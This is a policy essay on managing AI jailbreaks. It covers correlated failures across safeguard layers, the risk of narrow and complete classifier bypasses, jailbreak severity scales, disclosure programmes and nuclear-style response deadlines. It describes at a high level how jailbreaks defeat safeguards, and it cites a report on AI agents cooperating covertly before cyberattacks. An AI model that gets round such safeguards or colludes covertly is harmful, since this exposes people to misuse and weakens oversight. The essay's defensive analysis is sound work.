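Engineers reduce β by making safeguards different, for example by having them measure different things or use separate power supplies. The same seems to work for AI. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions by AI agents. There were 5.2% that both missed, compared with 1.1% if the judges had been independent. Pairing one of the judges with fixed rules came close to independence. Models from several companies may not be different enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 versions of a program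 that coding agents had written with 23 models, and still found substantial shared failure.

When safeguards share a weakness, a developer who learns that one has failed should think it more likely that the others have too. In the example of two identical filters, each has a 1% chance of missing a given attempt, but if one misses it, the chance that the other also does rises to about 11%.

The NRC applies this reasoning when it judges how serious a fault was. If poor maintenance has disabled one emergency generator, NRC analysts raise the estimated chance that the plant's other generators would also have failed. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* explains why they do this even when the other generators pass a test. Suppose a badly controlled procedure led a worker to set the switch on one valve wrongly. Inspectors may find the switch on a second valve set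 correctly, but the same procedure could have caused a different fault there.

A developer could make the mistake this rule guards against by concluding that its other safeguards are sound because they block a reported jailbreak. If the jailbreak worked because nobody had trained the safeguards on a certain kind of request, other requests of that kind may still get past all of them. The developer needs to find out why the jailbreak worked and test the safeguards more broadly for the same weakness.

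The NRC also does not treat good luck as evidence of safety. If its analysts gave full credit for everything that happened to work, they would calculate a risk of zero for any event that did not damage the reactor. Similarly, a jailbreak that nobody used for harm can still have created a serious risk. The NRC admits that its approach can overestimate or underestimate the danger.

### The breadth of a bypass and the time to repair it

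Most bypasses do not disable a whole layer. Suppose a narrow jailbreak defeats the classifier for 2% of harmful tasks and leaves the other layers working. If x is the share of attempts aimed at the opened tasks, then:

expected successes a year = 0.1 + 9.9x

If attackers spread their attempts evenly over all harmful tasks, x is 2% and the result is about 0.3, three times the normal risk. If a fifth of attempts go to the tasks the jailbreak opened, the result is about 2.1. If all attackers hear of the jailbreak and switch to those tasks, the result reaches 10, the same as if the classifier had failed completely.

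The harm also depends on how long the bypass stays open. Nuclear analysts add up the extra risk over the time a temporary fault lasts. The next table does this for the example, assuming that attempts come at a steady rate and that the repair fully restores the classifier.

| Extra expected successes if the bypass stays open for | One day | One week | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bypass, attempts spread evenly | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
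| Narrow bypass, a fifth of attempts on opened tasks | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Narrow bypass, all attempts on opened tasks | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 9.9 |
| Classifier fails completely | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 9.9 |

A complete failure that the developer repairs within a week adds about as much expected harm as a narrow bypass that stays open for a year without attracting attackers. A complete failure that lasts all year is about 50 times worse than either, but a government that knew only that "the safeguard failed" could not tell which of the three had happened. When a government chooses a response, the breadth of the failure and the time taken to repair it should therefore count for more than whether a bypass occurred.

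A quick repair can also keep a narrow bypass from becoming as dangerous as a wide one, because attackers need time to hear of a bypass and change their plans. Quick repair matters most for harms that an attacker can cause quickly, such as cyberattacks.

The least disruptive response to a narrow bypass is usually to block the tasks it opened until the repair is ready. This removes attackers' reason to switch to those tasks and doesn't affect other users, but it works only if the developer knows which tasks are open. If the jailbreak in the example opened 30% of harmful tasks rather than 2%, expected successes would be about 3 a year even with attempts spread evenly, and blocking the original 2% would achieve very little. When the breadth is unknown, there is a reasonable case for a wider restriction for a few days while testers measure it. The dispute over Fable 5 lacked a figure for breadth.

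Counting successes also treats every harmful task as equally bad. A jailbreak that works on the most destructive 2% of tasks is much worse than one that works on the mildest 2%, so a full calculation would weight each success by the damage it would do.

### What other models allow

Attackers can switch to a less protected model, a possibility the example has so far left out. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between them. These estimates assume the attacker uses FAR.AI's own tools, so the spread between models is more informative than any single estimate.

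Suppose that everyone the three layers stop then turns to a second model, equally capable but less well protected, where 5% of them succeed. Normally the first model accounts for 0.1 successes a year and the second for about 50. If the first model's classifier fails completely, successes with that model rise to 10 a year, but the total rises only from about 50 to 59.5. The classifier's risk achievement worth is therefore 100 for the developer's own product and about 1.2 for society as a whole.

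A safety case should give both figures. The first shows whether the developer is keeping its promises about its own product. The figure for society shows how much a government could achieve by restricting that product, which in this example is not very much. Better safeguards on the second model would reduce the total far more, since cutting that model's success rate from 5% to 0.5% would bring the total down from about 50 to about 5.

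This argument works only for harms that the second model can also help with. If the first model has a dangerous ability that no other model on the market has, attackers can't switch to another model, and the first model's classifier matters as much as it did in the original calculation.

Developers could also abuse the argument. If each points to a competitor with weaker safeguards, none has a reason to improve its own, and the total risk never falls. A government can reasonably consider the weakest model when deciding how urgently to act and still hold every developer to the same standard.

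### How far to trust the figures

The number of attempts is the least reliable input. Nobody knows how many people try to misuse AI models for serious harm, and incident records don't give an accurate count. According to Jackson and colleagues, these records often omit whether AI played a part, and companies may not report their failures. If the true number is 10,000 rather than 1,000, every estimate of expected successes rises tenfold, but the ratios between them stay the same. The finding that the classifier matters ten times as much as the monitoring is therefore more reliable than the estimate of 0.1 successes a year.

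The example also ignores that more people may try once a bypass makes success more likely. A much more detailed method from the research group SaferAI, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they also do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. They expect their method to underestimate the total if a few rare events cause most of the harm.

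The assumption of independence is another weak point. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models of AI risk make this assumption and that it is "rarely justified". Dropping it takes a lot of work because any two uncertain quantities might be related. A risk model with five such quantities has ten pairs, and one with ten has 45. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a pump or valve might fail, but AI models can do so many things, in so many settings, that nobody can write a complete list of their possible failures.

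Together, these uncertainties produce a very wide range of estimates. Suppose there are between 100 and 10,000 attempts a year, the classifier misses between 0.5% and 5% of them, and shared weaknesses defeat both the refusals and the classifier in up to 2% of attempts. The best case is then 0.005 successes a year, and the worst is about 25, or 5,000 times as many. A safety case that gave only the original figure of 0.1 would make the estimate look far more certain than it was.

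The worst values are unlikely to all occur at once, so the plausible range is narrower than combining them would suggest. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the risk each time, which shows how often the risk would exceed a given limit. This represents the uncertainty better than a single number, but one risk model takes experts up to a month of part-time work, and the result is still no more reliable than their opinions.

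Qualitative grades are quicker and avoid false precision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards allow words, numbers or something in between, depending on the purpose. But people can rarely prove a qualitative prediction wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a developer predicts a model will increase cyber damage tenfold and nothing happens, a reviewer knows that the estimate needs checking. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any result. Numbers also make limits enforceable. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

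A good compromise is to use broad bands with numerical limits, such as fewer than one success in ten years, between one in ten years and one a year, and more than one a year. A developer can place a risk in a band without a precise estimate, and a critic can still show that the band is wrong. Bands work badly near their edges, where a trivial change in the estimate can move a risk from one band to another. The original estimate of 0.1 lies on an edge, so the developer should say which other bands are plausible.

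Before refining any of these figures, a developer should find out which ones could change its decision. If the other values stay as in the original example, a shared weakness that affects 2% of attempts would raise the estimate from 0.1 to about 2.1 successes a year, just above the limit of two. The developer can measure that percentage before release by testing its layers together, which it can't do for the number of attackers.

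## Rating a failure and agreeing the response in advance

A detailed risk model can take experts weeks to build, but a government that hears of a jailbreak may want to act the same day. A severity rating, a graded score for how much danger a jailbreak creates, is much quicker to produce. Several organisations proposed such ratings after the dispute over Fable 5. But a rating does not determine what the company and the government should do next. American nuclear plants have rules that set the response to a failure before it happens.

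### Anthropic's draft scale

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results, or help that makes experts much faster, with severe consequences. Answers that only an expert could sort into good and bad score lower.
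- **Breadth** is how many different targets and tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

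Reviewers add the four scores and convert the total into a level. Adding makes sense on an exponential scale, where if each point triples the danger, two points multiply it by nine. But it also requires a point to mean about the same increase on every axis. In an invented example, one jailbreak gives novices slight help with many tasks, is easy to use and is public, so it scores 1, 3, 3 and 3. Another gives experts a devastating new ability but is narrow, difficult and secret, so it scores 4, 1, 0 and 0. The first totals 10 and the second 5, although many officials would worry more about the second.

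Anthropic treats the calculated level as a floor. Reviewers may raise it if they think the axes underestimate the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because one answer is alarming in itself, such as one that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. They might also raise it because a repair will take a long time, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others that are still open.

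The floor stops a company from calculating an awkward level and then justifying a lower one, but it does less to prevent low scores on the axes themselves. The capability gain score matters most here, because a zero ends the scoring and makes the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or public it is.

A later assessment can still produce a lower level, because Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer today would be CJS-0. Measuring against current tools is a sensible guide to what a restriction could achieve.

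### Other proposals

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, shortly before Anthropic published its draft. They overlap as follows.

| What reviewers judge | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the answers are | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it lasts through a long task | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much effort it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
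| How many people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for one question may give an attacker an explanation, while one that lasts through hours of independent work by an AI agent could carry out much of the attack. CNAS also covers every kind of misuse, so a jailbreak that enables both cyberattacks and biological weapons rates higher than one that enables only cyberattacks. Under its plan, the government agencies that rate jailbreaks would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

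In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also proposed a rating system. It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria are close to Anthropic's. A scale shared by competitors is more useful than one company's because a government can use it to compare failures across products, although the Forum's members still have a commercial interest in how their products are rated.

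Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government rate models instead of jailbreaks. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Officials could then tell how much a model's safeguards matter before any of them fails, which they cannot learn from a jailbreak rating.

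### What happened to software ratings

Anthropic modelled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Companies and governments have used CVSS for nearly two decades and know its faults well. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the basic score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether attackers are exploiting it, whether they can reach the affected computer or how much that computer matters to its owner. The article cites research in which using CVSS scores alone to decide which flaws to repair was no better than choosing at random.

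Java4Shell shows how difficult it can be to rate a failure. It is a flaw in Java, the software on which many business applications run, and a fix came out on 17 November 2026. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) rates it 8.1 (high). A Ukrainian news report, Компьютерное Обозрение's *Вразливість Java4Shell отримала критичний рейтинг 9,2 за CVSS 4.0* (2026), gives it 9.2 (critical) on the newest version of the severity scale. The flaw affects only fairly recent versions of Java on certain Intel and AMD servers, and CrowdSec had seen no mass exploitation by 30 November. Arntz (2026), in *Java4Shell*, called it a critical flaw "with a narrow reach".

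Log4Shell, by contrast, still has the maximum CVSS score of 10, but CrowdSec's *How to Prioritise CVEs by Real Exploitation, Beyond CVSS* (2026) gives it only 3 on the company's own measure of current attacks.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores. It now uses a decision tree, a series of questions about a flaw that leads to an action rather than a number. Federal agencies have 72 hours to repair the most dangerous flaws that attackers are already exploiting on publicly exposed systems.

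FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, has long said that the base score measures severity, not risk, and that users should adjust it to their own circumstances. Most users never did, so they chose which vulnerabilities to fix using the unadjusted score. The same could easily happen with a jailbreak rating once it appears in headlines.

Anthropic's draft avoids the Log4Shell problem because its ratings fall as public tools improve. But none of its axes covers whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, or what the jailbroken model controls. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The draft lets reviewers raise a level for anything the axes miss. That is fair in an early draft, which Anthropic published to attract this kind of criticism, but a finished scale should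 leave less to discretion because two reviewers may use it differently.

### When every model has the same weakness

Rating a failure against current tools can hide a danger that grows across the whole industry. Suppose jailbreaks let attackers get the same harmful help from four companies' models. Each company could rate its own failure CJS-0 because the other three models give the same help, even though attackers would be much better off than they were a year earlier.

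The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite approach to Anthropic's and scores a technique higher if it works on more models and more companies' products. A government can use Anthropic's approach to help decide whether to restrict one product, and 0DIN's to help decide whether the industry has a problem.

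Anthropic defends its baseline by arguing that when widely available models can find a flaw, defenders gain more than attackers because they can repair it. This is a good argument for software, but it works badly for biological weapons because people cannot repair themselves against a new pathogen as they would update a program. The draft covers only cyber misuse, and anyone who extends it to biology should reconsider the baseline first. Reviewers could also publish two ratings, one against today's tools and one against the tools available on a fixed date. The gap between them would show how far the baseline had moved.

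### How researchers report a jailbreak

Someone has to report a jailbreak before anyone can rate it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. In information sharing, developers, researchers and governments continuously exchange information to learn from one another. In incident reporting, someone formally notifies a government body about a particular event. Incident response is a third task, which is to limit the damage.

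In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member companies agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Independent researchers have much more limited ways to share what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report a jailbreak. Both companies pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher has to be accepted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the report by criteria the researcher cannot see.

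The agreements have no end date and cover weaknesses that the company has already fixed. They also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report weaknesses, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

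Other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields, so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The buttons also give researchers no way to describe a technique. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

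A company may have legal reasons to stay silent about a danger, because people it harms could later use a record of what it knew to show negligence. It also has a commercial reason to grade a jailbreak as minor, since developers like to advertise that their models survived outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and reports that even these developers dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for repairs.

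The exception is Anthropic's new unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure, since Anthropic still runs a closed programme for biological weapons, where the danger is at least as great.

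They want every developer to make four changes soon:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful answers and full prompts, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected companies.
- Publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the totals would be public.
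- Accept reports all year, on every serious kind of misuse.
- Regularly share jailbreak data and repairs with competitors.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive and grade reports, warn all affected companies and governments at the same time, and allow a limited time for repairs before the researcher could publish. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, although developers can choose not to take part.

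The proposals would correct the main weakness of self-grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also support Anthropic's draft scale and want developers to extend it to other catastrophic risks, but a shared scale is of little use if each company grades itself in private. However, the clearing house would create a new danger, because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models at once and thieves would want them. Critics of the Clipper chip had a similar fear about its store of keys. The clearing house would need to delete the details of each technique once the companies had fixed the vulnerabilities it exploits.

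### How long a reactor may run without a safeguard

Even when failures are reported better and graded more fairly, someone still has to decide how to respond. The strongest precedent for agreeing a response in advance is the technical specifications of American nuclear plants. These are part of each reactor's operating licence and list the safety equipment that must work while the reactor runs. They also state how long the reactor may keep running when some of that equipment fails, and what operators must do if they miss the deadline. The company that runs the plant proposes the specifications and cannot change them unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees.

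Emergency power is a good example. A reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel even after it shuts down. It normally gets this from the grid and typically has two diesel generators in reserve. The NRC's standard specifications for reactors designed by Westinghouse set these main deadlines when one of the two generators fails:

| Time since the failure | What operators must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 hour, then every 8 hours | Checked that power from the grid is available |
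| 24 hours | Established that the other generator does not share the fault, or tested it |
| 72 hours | Repaired the generator |
| 78 hours, if they have not repaired it | Stopped the nuclear reaction |
| 108 hours, if they have not repaired it | Cooled the reactor to a cold shutdown |

If both generators fail, operators have only two hours to restore one of them before the shutdown deadlines begin. The time allowed depends on how much protection is left. With the grid and one generator still working, a total loss of power within three days is unlikely, and a hurried shutdown carries some risk. The 24-hour check guards against a common-cause failure.

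The rules for restarting are just as definite. After an ordinary fault, the plant may return to normal operation once the equipment is working and has passed its tests. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, such as the maximum pressure in its cooling system, the company must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC gives permission.

The deadlines have exceptions. The NRC can let a plant run past one if shutting down would bring no safety benefit. It has also allowed some plants up to 14 days to repair a generator, after they calculated that the extra risk was small. In both cases the company has to justify the exception to the NRC.

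A deadline is useless if nobody knows that the equipment has failed. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, workers had left valves shut on a backup water supply, although the specifications did not allow the reactor to run that way. Operators found the shut valves eight minutes into the accident. Investigators concluded that this delay made little difference to the outcome, but the valves had already been shut, unnoticed, for much longer. Anthropic's biology classifiers similarly failed to run on some traffic for eleven months. A developer that adopted deadlines would also need frequent tests to detect the failures that trigger them.

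The deadlines should be shorter for AI than for nuclear power. A broken generator does no harm unless the grid also fails, but an attacker can use a jailbreak at once, and news of it may attract more attackers. Nuclear engineers also have decades of records about how often generators fail, while AI developers have few such records, so their first deadlines would be guesses that they would have to revise.

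### What a safety case could add

Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, which is a further reason to plan for failure. Developers' safety frameworks already specify when to halt a release, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

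A safety case could fill the gap with a five-part plan. The table separates what others have already proposed from what is only inferred from the nuclear rules.

| Part of the plan | Possible content | Published proposal | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | Narrow and universal jailbreaks, a classifier that stops running, theft of the model | Clymer and colleagues plan for a universal jailbreak | The longer list |
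| Fallback for each | Send affected requests to a weaker model, or limit the model to verified users | CNAS matches responses to severity, from a repair to cutting off the public | Choosing the fallback for each failure before release |
| Evidence for a pause | Outside testers reproduce the jailbreak and get dangerous help that other public models do not give | CNAS wants officials to reproduce jailbreaks and try them on other models | Making the result an automatic trigger |
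| Limit on the pause | Seven days, unless testers confirm the danger | None of these proposals sets one | The whole idea |
| Conditions for lifting it | The repair stops the technique and close variants in an outside test | None of these proposals sets them | The whole idea |

Suppose, under a hypothetical plan, a researcher reports a jailbreak that seems to help with cyberattacks. The developer has four hours to start rerouting the affected kinds of requests to a weaker model, which most users don't notice. Outside testers then have 24 hours to try the jailbreak on harder tasks and on competitors' models. If they find that it gives only help attackers could already get, the developer stops rerouting when a fix is ready. If they need more time, or rerouting does not contain the problem, the developer limits the model to verified users for up to seven days.

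The hardest choice is what should happen when the seven days run out. Nuclear rules offer little help, because they limit how long a reactor may run without a safeguard but not how long it may stay shut. The plan could end a pause based on an unconfirmed report after seven days unless officials gave written reasons to extend it, because they might otherwise act on a suspicion and then lose interest. A pause based on confirmed danger would last until the developer met the conditions for lifting it, since automatic expiry could return a model to the public while a confirmed route to a biological weapon was still open.

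The plan also needs a named person with the authority to restrict the model, preferably somebody whose pay does not depend on sales. A developer could still keep the response deadline from starting by disputing that a report is genuine. An independent clearing house would help most here, because the deadline could run from the moment it confirmed the jailbreak. The proposed framework for government hazard levels goes further by placing independent examiners inside the companies.

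### Whether a government would follow the plan

One objection is that a company's document does not bind a government. Officials could praise the plan and still send an export control letter. They might have good reason to, such as intelligence about an attacker that they cannot share with the company.

The objection is correct about the law, but nuclear specifications do not bind the regulator completely either. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down even when its specifications allow it to keep running. In March 1979 it shut down five reactors after an error was found in the calculations of how well their pipes would withstand earthquakes. The specifications cover the failures engineers expect, and the NRC keeps its wider powers for the rest. A plan for AI safeguards could work the same way if officials reviewed it before the product's release and agreed to follow it unless they had a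 specific reason not to. They would then have a tested alternative to withdrawing the whole product, and would have to explain why it was not enough if they withdrew the product anyway.

Agreement will be difficult while each side keeps its standards private. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities in August 2026 but chose not to publish it. A developer cannot prepare evidence for a test it has not seen. Officials may have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but those reasons do not apply to the kinds of response a bad result would bring.

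A statute could bind officials more firmly, and Anthropic has drafted one. Its bill would let the US government block a model only if at least 50 people faced imminent death or serious harm, or if the model might cause at least $1 billion of property damage, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). Companies would know when the government could block a model. But a jailbreak that gave real help with a biological weapon might not meet the threshold for months, because the harm would not be imminent while the attacker still had to build the weapon. The threshold is reasonable for a long ban but too high for a pause of a few days while testers find out what a jailbreak can do. Congress could set a lower threshold for a short pause and require stronger evidence for each extension.
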